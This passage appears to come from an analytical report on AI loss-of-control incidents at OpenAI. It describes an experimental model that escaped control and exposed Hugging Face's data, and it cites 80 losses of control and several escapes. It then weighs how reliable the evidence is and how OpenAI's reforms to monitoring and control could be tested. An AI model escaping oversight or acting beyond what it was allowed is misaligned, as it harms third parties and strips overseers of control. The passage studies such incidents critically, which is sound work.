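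The incident was only partly correctable. OpenAI could shut down the experimental model, lock away its weights and move training offline, but it could not undo the exposure of Hugging Face's data. Correction was possible largely because the model had never left the company's control, and even then finding one remaining version took six days. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon, and nobody could lock away weights that had already been published.

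### What so few incidents can establish

These incidents are a small and unusual sample. Most occurred in tests with reduced safeguards, and agents that customers use may fail in different ways. Developers will also find more failures if they search harder, so a higher count could mean that monitoring has improved, that models have become less safe, or both. The figure of 80 losses of control would be easier to interpret if OpenAI had published how many test and training runs it came from.

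Most of the details come from the companies. Wijk and colleagues provide the best independent check, but they spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine the warnings in May, OpenAI's response or its reforms. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say they disclosed in it any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. California, as a plaintiff, has its own reasons to select the worst facts for its complaint.

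There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows how many escapes would have occurred in the autumn if OpenAI had changed nothing, or if it had moved training offline in July. OpenAI changed its test environments, monitoring, training and emergency procedures within a few months. Changing so much at once was sensible after a serious failure, but it makes it hard to tell which change helped, as Popper warned about large reforms. OpenAI could find out more by running the old and new controls side by side on the same tasks in its offline environment, and letting the outside evaluators publish the results.
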